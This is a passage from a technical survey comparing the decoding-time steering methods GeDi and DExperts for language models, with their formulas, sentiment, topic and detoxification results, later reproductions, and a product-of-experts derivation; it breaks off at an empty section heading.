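The second term, L_d, is useful because L_g mostly depends on predictions unrelated to the label. A model that gets better at predicting punctuation and actors' names reduces L_g even if both codes benefit equally and the posterior stays the same. L_d depends only on the comparison between the codes. It is also the only term that contains γ and the class bias, so training can't adjust them without it. But a model could minimise L_d while giving poor probabilities to all text, so L_g is still needed to keep it a good language model.

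Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trace this trade-off to a 2001 analysis by Ng and Jordan, who found that generative classifiers learn from fewer examples but have a higher error once there is plenty of data. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-2) from scratch on nine classification datasets and found that the pattern depends on model size. With one layer, only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data grew. With twelve layers, the generative classifiers did better when labelled examples were scarce. These results apply only loosely to GeDi, whose reference model is pretrained, but they suggest that a large generative classifier may not need much discriminative training.

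The preprint's results are mixed. Krause and colleagues found that values of λ below 1 improved classification accuracy, while values closer to 1 gave better perplexity. They also measured label fidelity, the share of generated texts that match their control code, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Label fidelity was 75.3% with λ = 1 and between 79% and 81.8% with lower values. When the models guided GPT-2 XL towards a topic, 74% of texts matched it with λ = 0.8 and 61% with λ = 1. But the discriminative term did not help with detoxification. Average toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3 was 1.17 with λ = 0.6 and 1.13 with λ = 1, and a difference of 0.04 over 100 texts is too small to favour either.

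The published version drops the discriminative loss, along with several of the other additions:

| | Preprint, 2020 | Published version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | λL_g + (1 − λ)L_d | L_g only |
| Scale γ and class bias | Included | Removed |
| Filter | Also keeps every token with a posterior above τ | No τ |
| Human toxicity ratings | Average on a scale of 1 to 3 | Share of texts that most raters called toxic |
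| Topic evaluation | Includes human ratings of relevance | Automatic classifier, including topics left out of training |

The two versions use different tests, so the table cannot show how much control the removed parts provided, but the published results are strong without them.

### Many topics, and topics outside the training data

The undesired code is the opposite of the desired one when there are two classes, but with four news topics, "sports" has no natural opposite. Comparing it with every other topic would take one pass per topic. GeDi therefore turns each topic into a yes-or-no question. The desired code is "true" followed by the topic's name, and the undesired code is "false" followed by the same name. The model learns "true sports" from sports articles and "false sports" from articles on other subjects. GeDi then needs only two passes, however many topics there are.

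The name of the topic is an ordinary word, so users can also try words that were never labels in training, which is called zero-shot control. Krause and colleagues tested this by training four reference models on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, each with a different topic left out. The models guided GPT-2 XL as it continued short openings of news stories, and a RoBERTa classifier labeled the topic of each result. The table shows how often the label matched the intended topic.

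| Topic | GPT-2 XL, unsteered | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic left out | Reference model alone, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 50% |

Without training on the topic, GeDi improved most over unsteered GPT-2 XL on sports and business. "World" improved by only 8 points, perhaps because the word is a vague label for world news. The science result of 84% is less impressive because 68% of the unsteered texts were already about science. Krause and colleagues suggest that zero-shot control works because the reference model starts with GPT-2's numerical representations of words, which are similar for related words. What it learned about "true sports" may therefore apply to "true space".

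The GeDi paper also tries more specific words on the opening "In a shocking finding". The code for space produced a story about a NASA discovery near Proxima Centauri, and the code for fire produced one about an arson investigation. Steering by topic did not make the text more accurate. The code for history produced a story about newly found documents on Richard II. The story described him as a descendant of Henry VIII, who was born about ninety years after Richard's death.

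In the preprint, Krause and colleagues also had people rate how relevant the texts were to the four topics in GeDi's training data. They report in their article on the method that GeDi controlled the topic very well by these ratings and kept the linguistic quality high.

### Human ratings of sentiment

In the published sentiment experiment, Krause and colleagues took 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, and generated continuations with 14 combinations of model and settings. The reference model had learned sentiment from IMDb film reviews, so books were a new kind of text for it. Three paid raters scored each continuation from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book. They also said whether it read like an Amazon review or a film review.

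The table gives the averages for greedy decoding. Where there are two numbers, the first is for steering towards positive text and the second for steering towards negative text.

| Method | Positivity | Resemblance to a book | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| GeDi | 3.73 / 2.15 | 4.18 / 4.21 | 4.43 / 4.06 |
| PPLM | 3.70 / 2.57 | 4.31 / 4.31 | 4.37 / 4.21 |
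| Reference model alone | 3.13 / 2.30 | 3.18 / 2.70 | 3.83 / 3.68 |
| CTRL | 2.85 / 2.87 | 3.76 / 3.59 | 3.99 / 4.07 |

The most informative comparison is between GeDi and the reference model alone, because both use the same weights. When the reference model generated the text, the positive code did not make it more positive than unsteered GPT-2 XL's, and 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews. When the reference model only reweighted GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities, positivity rose to 3.73 and fewer than 5% of the texts resembled film or Amazon reviews. CTRL's texts read like Amazon reviews 27% of the time, compared with 29% in the preprint.

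GeDi's advantage over PPLM depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the two were practically equal at producing positive text, and GeDi was better at producing negative text. With top-p sampling, GeDi was significantly better at both, scoring 3.82 against PPLM's 3.47 for positive text and 2.04 against 2.56 for negative text, where lower is better. It was also about 30 times faster.

Negative steering also made the text worse. Under greedy decoding, fluency fell significantly, from 4.35 to 4.06. With sampling, resemblance to a book fell from 4.45 to 4.01.

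The RoBERTa classifier found the intended sentiment in 96 to 100% of GeDi's texts, but human raters gave the positive ones an average of only 3.73 to 3.82 out of 5. The results differ partly because the classifier chooses between two labels, so it counts a mildly positive text as a complete success. The classifier and the reference model were also both trained on film reviews, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

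### Detoxification

Krause and colleagues trained a second reference model on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, with the codes "clean" and "dirty". In the preprint, raters scored continuations of 100 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Krause and colleagues report that average toxicity fell from 1.45 for GPT-2 XL to 1.17 with the jointly trained guide and to 1.13 with the purely generative one. Linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4 with the jointly trained guide, but the increase was borderline significant.

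The published experiment directly measured how many texts were toxic, which the average does not show. Krause and colleagues started with non-toxic prompts, drew 32 continuations of each from GPT-2 XL, and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations a classifier rated most toxic on average. Three people then labelled each new text, and the majority label was used.

| Base model and decoding | Unsteered | GeDi | PPLM |
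|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL, top-p | 49% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57% | 21% | not possible |

GeDi reduced toxicity by more than half in every row and hardly changed fluency. With greedy decoding it was no better than PPLM, but it was clearly better with sampling. The reference model alone produced toxic text for 37% of the prompts, so some of the improvement may occur because a model trained on an even mix of clean and toxic comments reacts differently to these prompts.

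The GPT-3 result shows that GeDi needs little access to the model it steers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the reference model. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens. Krause and colleagues reweighted those 100, gave all other tokens zero probability, chose a token, added it to the text, and sent the text back for the next step. PPLM would not have worked here because it needs the model's hidden states, which the interface did not provide.

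The GeDi paper also includes an automatic test on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, in which Perspective API scored the most toxic of ten sampled continuations. On non-toxic prompts, GeDi reduced the share with at least one toxic continuation from 0.25 to 0.04, while PPLM reduced it to 0.15. On prompts that were already toxic, GeDi reduced the share only from 0.98 to 0.89, so it rarely kept all ten continuations non-toxic. The automatic results for GPT-3 are doubtful, because unsteered GPT-3 has exactly the same scores and standard deviations as unsteered GPT-2 XL with greedy decoding, which may be a copying error. The human ratings are better evidence for GPT-3.

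### Later tests by other researchers

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested GeDi and eleven other systems on the same four sets of prompts, using each system's original settings. Three classifiers judged each text. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported, but GeDi still did well. On average, 91.2% of its texts had the intended sentiment, which put it third of 13 entries, just ahead of Llama 2 70B with a simple instruction (90.7%). It matched the intended topic 84.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the instructed Llama model. GeDi was almost perfect at producing negative sentiment, but weaker and more variable on positive sentiment.

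These scores probably overstate GeDi's performance a little. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, the same dataset as GeDi's own topic model. For sentiment, the two classifiers trained on film reviews scored GeDi at 95% and 97.6%, while the one trained on Yelp reviews scored it at 81%. The Yelp classifier tends to miss positive texts, which would explain some of the gap, but it scored two other leading systems at 89% and 92%.

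GeDi was also among the least fluent systems. Lorandi and Belz measured fluency with SLOR, a text's log-probability per token, corrected for how rare the individual words are. GeDi scored about 11.5 on both tasks, ranking 11th of 13 for sentiment and 10th of 11 for topics. But it had the highest share of distinct two-word and three-word sequences. Aggressive steering could explain both results, since it pushes the base model towards words it would rarely choose.

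GeDi did much worse in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on newer base models and mostly different attributes. With Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of GeDi's texts had the intended reading level and 22% had the intended politeness, compared with 37% and 57% for a plain prompt. Both attributes had three possible levels. On toxicity control, GeDi reached 53%, barely above the prompt's 50%. The paper's own method adds a fixed bonus to words typical of the desired class, but only among the base model's most likely candidates. It scored 85% on reading level, 77% on politeness and 78% on toxicity control.

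It is surprising that a fixed word bonus did so much better, because such bonuses worked so poorly in earlier experiments. The politeness result is especially odd, because a method with no effect should get about a third right if the three levels are equally common. GeDi's settings may have been unsuitable for these tasks, and An and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method. Still, GeDi's good results come mainly from sentiment, toxicity and news topics, where single words often reveal the class. Reading level depends more on how sentences fit together, and there is little evidence that GeDi can control it.

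## DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", skips GeDi's classifier and applies the difference between two reference models directly to the base model's logits.

### The rule

The expert is a language model fine-tuned on text with the desired attribute, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on text with the undesired attribute. All three models read the text so far, h, and each computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Call the base model's logits z, the expert's z⁺ and the anti-expert's z⁻. The next token comes from the distribution

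softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where α is the steering strength. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax cancels such constants. The rule is therefore equivalent to

P(x | h) × (P⁺(x | h) / P⁻(x | h))^α, rescaled to sum to one.

If a token is twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, its weight doubles at α = 1, quadruples at α = 2 and rises about ninefold at α = 3.2. DExperts compares the two reference models only on the next token, so it has no prior, running totals or division by length.

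Here is the rule applied to the three-token example from the section on GeDi, with the positive code's probabilities as the expert's and the negative code's as the anti-expert's:

| Candidate | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| long | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

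At α = 1 the products are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.05, and dividing them by their sum, 1.75, gives the probabilities. GeDi with ω = 1 left "long" as the most likely token, at 0.54. Its multipliers for "great" and "long" were 0.86 and 0.50, so the probability of "great" relative to "long" rose by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 6 for DExperts. A given value of α therefore steers much more strongly than the same value of ω.

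Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is offensive, so a list of banned words would allow both. But a model trained on toxic comments gives "her" more probability than "his", and subtracting its logits makes "her" less likely. On their slides, the man grabs her hand while she tries to pull away in the unsteered model's continuation, but with DExperts he grabs the car keys and flees.

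### Truncating before steering

DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before it applies the reference models. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, it sets the logit of every token outside the base model's top-p set to minus infinity. It then adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits and samples from the resulting distribution without truncating again.

The order of truncation and reweighting matters because a ratio of two small probabilities can be very large. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.00001, the expert gives it 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.00001. The ratio is 100, and at α = 2 it multiplies the token's weight by 10,000, to 0.1. The token would then compete with words that have a probability of 10% under the base model, and a truncation rule applied afterwards might well keep it. Truncating first removes the token, however large its ratio is.

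This limits steering to tokens that already have a high probability under the base model. If a single token has more than 90% of the probability, it is the only one left, and steering has no effect at that step.

### Using the anti-expert alone

Examples of the undesired attribute may be the only data available. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the base model serves as its own expert. Replacing z⁺ with z gives

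softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻),

which multiplies each base probability by (P / P⁻)^α.

This ratio reflects every difference between the base model's training text and the anti-expert's. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while the toxic anti-expert was trained on online comments. If a harmless word were ten times as common in comments as on web pages, the anti-expert alone would make it a hundred times less likely at α = 2. DExperts therefore includes an expert trained on non-toxic comments from the same source, which removes this effect just as GeDi's two codes cancel the vocabulary of film reviews. Liu and colleagues note that no model is truly free of social biases, but the expert only has to contrast well with the anti-expert.

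Using the anti-expert alone also steers less strongly toward positive words. In the three-token example with α = 2, it gives probabilities of 0.35 for "great", 0.61 for "long" and 0.03 for "dull". This nearly eliminates the negative word, but most of the probability goes to the neutral word, which the base model already preferred.

### Detoxification

For the toxicity experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments from a public Jigsaw dataset. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They made both models in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, and used them to steer GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million.

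Liu et al. drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and set α to 2. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. The table lists DExperts once for each size of its reference models.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
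| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, these toxicity probabilities would mean that about 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, compared with 1.0% for GeDi and 0.5% for DExperts (large). DExperts was about as fluent as DAPT, the version of GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic web pages, but its toxicity probability was roughly a third of DAPT's.

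Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the anti-expert. Generating text directly from the non-toxic expert hardly helped, while subtracting the anti-expert from the base model cut the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.191. Adding the expert lowered it further, to 0.128, but mainly improved the quality of the text. Perplexity fell from 52 to 32, and Dist-3, which measures the variety of three-word sequences, recovered from 0.73 to 0.84.

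The smallest reference models reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest ones, but the generated text was somewhat less fluent. Liu and colleagues also found that DExperts works with GPT-3 and with far less training data.

In the human evaluation, raters compared DExperts (large) with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi in 960 pairs of continuations. Three people judged which text in each pair was less toxic, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt, with the option of rating the two as equal. They chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives, and found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. They chose DExperts as less toxic only 10% more often than GPT-2. The automatic evaluation shows a larger difference, a drop from 0.520 to 0.128, because it uses the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw one randomly chosen continuation from each system. Most of GPT-2's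 continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless, so the two texts in most pairs differ little in toxicity.

The experiment did not include toxic prompts, on which GeDi had done much worse in its developers' own tests.

### Sentiment

Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment expert and anti-expert on SST-5, a collection of short texts from film reviews that people had rated from very negative to very positive. They used fewer than 5,000 texts for each model.

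To test whether the models could steer text on other subjects, DExperts used openings of 4 to 10 tokens from web pages as prompts. GPT-2 Large continued each prompt 25 times, and a sentiment classifier labelled the continuations. A prompt counted as neutral if 12 or 13 of its continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if 24 or 25 were. The hard test was to produce positive text from negative prompts and negative text from positive ones.

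The table shows the percentage of continuations with the intended sentiment. The two perplexities are for positive and negative steering.

| Method | Neutral to positive | Negative to positive | Neutral to negative | Positive to negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 29 |
| DExperts, large | 94 | 36 | 96 | 64 | 46 / 46 |
| DExperts, medium | 94 | 33 | 96 | 60 | 43 / 43 |
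| DExperts, small | 95 | 32 | 96 | 55 | 42 / 40 |
| GeDi | 86 | 27 | 91 | 60 | 58 / 84 |
| Expert for the target sentiment alone | 80 | 44 | 76 | 38 | 64 / 65 |
| DAPT | 77 | 14 | 67 | 13 | 31 / 33 |
| CTRL | 62 | 19 | 62 | 21 | 44 / 36 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 61 | 4 | 66 | 6 | 46 / 44 |
| PPLM | 53 | 9 | 61 | 10 | 142 / 182 |

On neutral prompts, DExperts almost always produced the target sentiment. When the prompt had the opposite sentiment, it succeeded on about a third of negative prompts and nearly two thirds of positive ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive passage negative than the reverse.

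On negative prompts, the positive expert alone produced positive continuations more often than DExperts, 44% against 36%, because it changed the subject. Liu and colleagues show this on their slides with the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from". The positive expert's continuation praised the emotions and fresh premise of a story, and the negative expert's was about old Hollywood. When both models steered GPT-2, the text stayed on automation. The positive version recommended "experience and research", and the negative version predicted that automation would fail because its logic was incoherent.

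The anti-expert alone produced positive continuations for only 4% of the negative prompts, although a similar version had worked well against toxicity. Moving away from toxic text is usually enough because most text is non-toxic, but moving away from negative text may lead to neutral text, such as "long" in the three-token example. The comparison with the full method slightly understates what an anti-expert can do, since the anti-expert ran at a strength of 2 and the full method at 3.2.

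Human raters largely agreed with the classifier. On negative prompts, they rated DExperts' text as more positive, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt than text from all the alternatives. On positive prompts, they preferred its negative text to that of GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and relevant.

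Liu and colleagues also made a first attempt at rewriting sentences. They replaced the base model with BART, which reads a whole sentence and can reproduce it, and steered its output with the sentiment models. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". A complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which loses most of the content. The reference models received only the part of the new sentence that BART had already written, not the original sentence. Liu and colleagues describe these examples as selected and say the approach needs more work.

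### Changing the steering strength

The steering strength, α, can change from one text to the next without retraining. Liu and colleagues varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and found a smooth trade-off, with stronger sentiment and higher perplexity the further α was from zero. They chose 3.2 because beyond about that point, fluency kept falling but sentiment grew little stronger. The curve for toxicity, with α between 1.0 and 2.2, looked similar.

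Reversing the sign of α steers generation towards the undesired attribute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models that detoxify text could therefore also be used to generate hateful text.

Fluency may still drop sharply at stronger settings, even if the curve is smooth over this range. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe "attribute collapse", in which the fluency of methods of this kind deteriorates rapidly once the strength passes a critical value. They attribute this to the large gap between words that express the attribute and words that only hold a sentence together.

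In their example, the text so far is "The painting". A positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05, so the positive-to-negative ratios are 10 and 0.6. Under the DExperts rule with α = 3.2, the probability of "good" relative to "of" would rise by a factor of about 8,000, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical. Truncating the base model's distribution to its likely tokens first prevents this if "good" is not among them, but a loose truncation rule may keep it.

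Zhong and colleagues address this by replacing each probability P from the attribute models with −1/ln(P) before comparing them. This keeps the tokens in the same order but compresses the differences. The ratio for "good" falls from 10 to 2, and the ratio for "of" rises from 0.6 to 0.85. With this change, perplexity stayed within a stable range as they increased the steering strength.

### Is DExperts better than GeDi?

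Liu and colleagues conclude that combining language models' probabilities directly steers text more effectively than using them to estimate class probabilities. That is a claim about two formulas, but their experiments compared two complete systems, which differed in several other ways:

| | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment training data | IMDb film reviews | SST-5 film reviews |
| Reference models | One GPT-2 Medium with two control codes | Two separate GPT-2 models, in three sizes |
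| Strength | ω = 30, as its developers recommended | α = 2 or 3.2, chosen from trade-off curves |
| Repetition penalty | 1.2 | None reported |
| Choice of candidate tokens | Filter based on the attribute posterior | Top-p on the base model, before steering |

The size of the reference models explains little of the gap in toxicity between DExperts and GeDi. With medium models, the same size as GeDi's, DExperts had a toxicity probability of 0.125, compared with 0.217 for GeDi, and it beat GeDi even with small models. Size matters more for sentiment. DExperts matched GeDi's 60% at turning positive prompts negative when it used medium models, and did worse with small ones. It beat GeDi in the other three sentiment tests at every size.

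The training data could have favoured DExperts on sentiment, particularly because the classifier that scored the results was also trained on SST-5. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a new GeDi model on SST-5. It did about 1 to 2% worse than the original, so they kept the original in the comparison. This makes it unlikely that training on IMDb put GeDi at a disadvantage, although SST-5 is small and a class-conditional model might need more examples than a pair of separate experts. They report no similar check for toxicity.

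The decoding settings are harder to dismiss. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Since ordinary text often repeats words such as "the", this makes the output less predictable and raises its perplexity. GeDi also had the highest share of distinct words in the toxicity experiment, 0.62 against 0.58 for unsteered GPT-2, as such a penalty would produce. Some of the difference between perplexities of 60 and 32 may therefore come from the penalty rather than from Bayes' rule. The truncation step is also separate from the DExperts formula, since GeDi could discard the base model's least likely tokens before reweighting too.

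Liu and colleagues chose α after comparing results for many values, but tested GeDi at a single strength that its developers had selected for other experiments. A fair test would vary both strengths and compare the resulting curves. Still, changing GeDi's ω alone would probably not reverse the result for toxicity, because GeDi was both more toxic and less fluent than DExperts, and changing the strength usually improves one of these and worsens the other.

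### Comparisons by other researchers

Zhong and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. They used the public code of both methods to steer the same base model, GPT-2 Medium, and sampled from at most 200 tokens at each step. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews measured sentiment, and three people rated 100 texts per method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Intended sentiment | Perplexity | Human: sentiment | Human: fluency | Human: relevance to prompt |
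|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 3.38 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.51 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 4.03 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

GeDi and DExperts controlled sentiment equally well here but differed in fluency. Human raters also noticed the difference, although the gap between 2.60 and 3.02 is much smaller than the gap in perplexity. GeDi's public code may still have applied its repetition penalty. Air-Decoding's lead should be treated with caution because its own developers reported these results.

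Zhong and colleagues left DExperts out of their test on four news topics, saying that it cannot handle more than two classes. But Liu and colleagues point out that the formula can add the logits of several experts and subtract those of several anti-experts, though they did not try this.

In the comparison by Lorandi and Belz, DExperts produced the intended sentiment 50.4% of the time, the lowest score of all, compared with 91.2% for GeDi. A system that ignored the requested sentiment or always steered in the same direction would score 50%, because half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative. DExperts scored within half a percentage point of that figure with all three classifiers.

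The most likely explanation is a fault in the set-up. Most of the test prompts were neutral openings from web pages. Liu and colleagues had measured success rates of about 95% on prompts of this kind, and Zhong and colleagues had obtained nearly the same rate with the public code. Another system in the study, Multi CTG, also scored at chance, with 50.1% for sentiment, 24.9% for four topics and 12.5% for both together. DExperts was somewhat more fluent than GeDi, with a perplexity of 65 against 99, but that means little if the steering did not work as intended.

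Newer detoxification papers often list GeDi and DExperts without rerunning them. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a toxicity probability of 0.015 for its own method, which predicts continuations with a neural version of the hidden Markov model in TRACE. Like Weng and colleagues, it sets the 2021 scores for GeDi and DExperts beside a newer score for unsteered GPT-2, so it offers no new evidence about which of those two is better.

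GeDi and DExperts kept their order when their text was rescored with a newer version of Perspective API. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, by Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, used a 2023 version to rescore the continuations from Liu and colleagues' experiment. The scores changed, but GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts kept almost the same positions relative to one another. DAPT came out relatively less toxic than before. UDDIA, a newer method, had been compared against other methods' old scores. Rescoring lowered its average maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to those methods once all the text was scored at the same time.

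*UniDetox* (2025) uses the idea behind DExperts to produce training data. It subtracts a toxic model's predictions from GPT-2 XL's while generating text, then fine-tunes other models on that text. The paper reports that this removes more toxicity than DExperts while preserving the models' general language ability. Within a family of models, DExperts can use one anti-expert for every base model that has the same tokenizer, so the paper overstates the problem when it says that DExperts needs a toxic model for every model it steers. Needing separate toxic models is still a real obstacle across families.

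### Logit-level steering in 2026

An and colleagues, who found that GeDi did poorly on newer base models, also tested DExperts in the same study, which was first released in January 2026 and revised in October. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, rewrite online requests to be polite, neutral or impolite, and continue prompts with or without toxicity. GPT-4o then classified each text.

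The paper's own method, SWAI, is the fixed word bonus that outperformed GeDi. It scores each token by how much more common it is in labelled texts of the desired class than in texts of other classes. At each step, SWAI adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the base model's 100 most likely. This multiplies the probability of each of them relative to the other 50 by about 4.5.

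DExperts did better than GeDi on politeness and toxicity but not on reading level, where its Cohen's κ was zero, meaning that the intended level matched the level GPT-4o assigned no more often than expected by chance. SWAI had the highest accuracy overall, but DExperts had a higher F1 on toxicity. F1 combines precision, the share of texts labelled as a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of texts in that class that are labelled correctly. The percentages for GeDi and DExperts appear to be based on only 77 or 78 texts, so small differences between them are not informative.

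DExperts failed on reading level even though individual words probably carry enough information about it. The tokens with high scores for elementary text include "people", "very" and "because", and those for advanced text include "which", "rather" and "potential". When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the scores for a different level, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. An expert and an anti-expert could have learned the same preferences from the same texts.

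The set-up may explain more, because the middle of the three reading levels has no obvious anti-expert. The rewritten articles could also run to 1,000 tokens, fifty times the length of the continuations in the 2021 experiments, so there are far more points at which strong steering could derail the text.

Tuning also affects the scores. With a bonus of 1.0 instead of 1.5, SWAI's accuracy on reading level fell from 84.5% to 64.7%. Bonuses of 2.0 and above also reduced it, because the text became less coherent and its level harder to recognise. An unsuitable α or ω could easily lower the accuracy of DExperts or GeDi by twenty points too. The scores also depend on the judge. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave SWAI almost the same accuracy as GPT-4o did, but three human annotators recognised the intended level in only 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts.

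## Products of experts, and how the two methods are related

Liu and colleagues call DExperts a product of experts, a term more than twenty years older than their method. The same mathematics also describes GeDi's weighting step, so it shows where the two methods differ.

### Multiplying and averaging

The usual way to combine several probabilistic models is to average their probabilities, which gives a mixture. Drawing from a mixture amounts to picking one of the models at random and using it to generate the output. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed multiplying the probabilities instead and rescaling the results to sum to one:

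P(x) = Q₁(x) × Q₂(x) × … × Qₙ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the products over every possible x.

One of Hinton's examples is a pair of sentence models, one for agreement of tenses and the other for agreement in number between subject and verb. Suppose the text so far is "Yesterday the dogs" and there are three candidates, with made-up probabilities:

| Candidate | Tense model | Number model | Average | Product, rescaled |
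|---|---|---|---|---|
| were | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| was | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.255 | 0.04 |
| are | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.04 |

The average produces a grammatical error about half the time, and the product about 8% of the time. A low probability from one model is enough to rule a candidate out in a product, whereas in an average the candidate remains likely if any other model gives it a high probability. A model with no information, which gives every candidate the same probability, has no effect on a product because it multiplies all the candidates by the same number, and rescaling removes that number.

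Hinton trained the models in a product together so that each could specialise. Separately trained models overlap, so multiplying them counts the same evidence twice, just as squaring a classifier's probability does. Hinton therefore says that separately trained models must be raised to fractional powers before they are multiplied. Statisticians had studied weighted products of existing models, called "logarithmic opinion pools", and these pools are closer to what DExperts does. For sequence data, Hinton also multiplies the probabilities of whole sequences, whereas DExperts multiplies and rescales probabilities at every token.

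### What a weighted product minimises

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derive weighted products from an optimisation problem. Given models Q₁ … Qₙ with weights w₁ … wₙ, they look for the next-token distribution P that minimises

Σ wᵢ × KL(P ‖ Qᵢ), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over the vocabulary.

With positive weights, this is the distribution that differs least from all the models together. Let W be the sum of the weights. Collecting the logarithms turns the expression into

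W × Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / ΠQᵢ(x)^(wᵢ/W)], where Π means the product over all the models.

The product in the denominator usually doesn't sum to one over the vocabulary. Call its sum Z, and let P\* be the product divided by Z. The expression then equals

W × KL(P ‖ P\*) − W × log Z.

Only the KL term depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If W is positive, the minimum is therefore at P = P\*, the weighted product with exponents wᵢ/W. If W is negative, minimizing means making P as different as possible from P\*, which has no useful answer. Every model must also give every token a non-zero probability, or the divergences are undefined.

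An ordinary product of two models still has this problem. With equal weights, the exponents should be ½ each, which would give "were" a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.92. DExperts avoids the problem because its weights (1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert) sum to 1, so the exponents equal the weights. When all three models give the same probabilities, the result is the same too, with no double counting.

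The terms for the expert and the anti-expert also combine:

α × KL(P ‖ P⁺) − α × KL(P ‖ P⁻) = −α × Σ P(x) × log(P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))

DExperts therefore balances closeness to the base model against a high average log-ratio, which plays the part of a reward. Dekoninck and colleagues treat classifier-based methods such as FUDGE in the same way, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the score. Leaving out GeDi's filter, the two methods solve the same problem with different scores:

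- DExperts minimises KL(P ‖ base) − α × the average of log(P⁺ / P⁻).
- GeDi minimises KL(P ‖ base) − ω × the average of log P(c | h, x).

### Negative exponents

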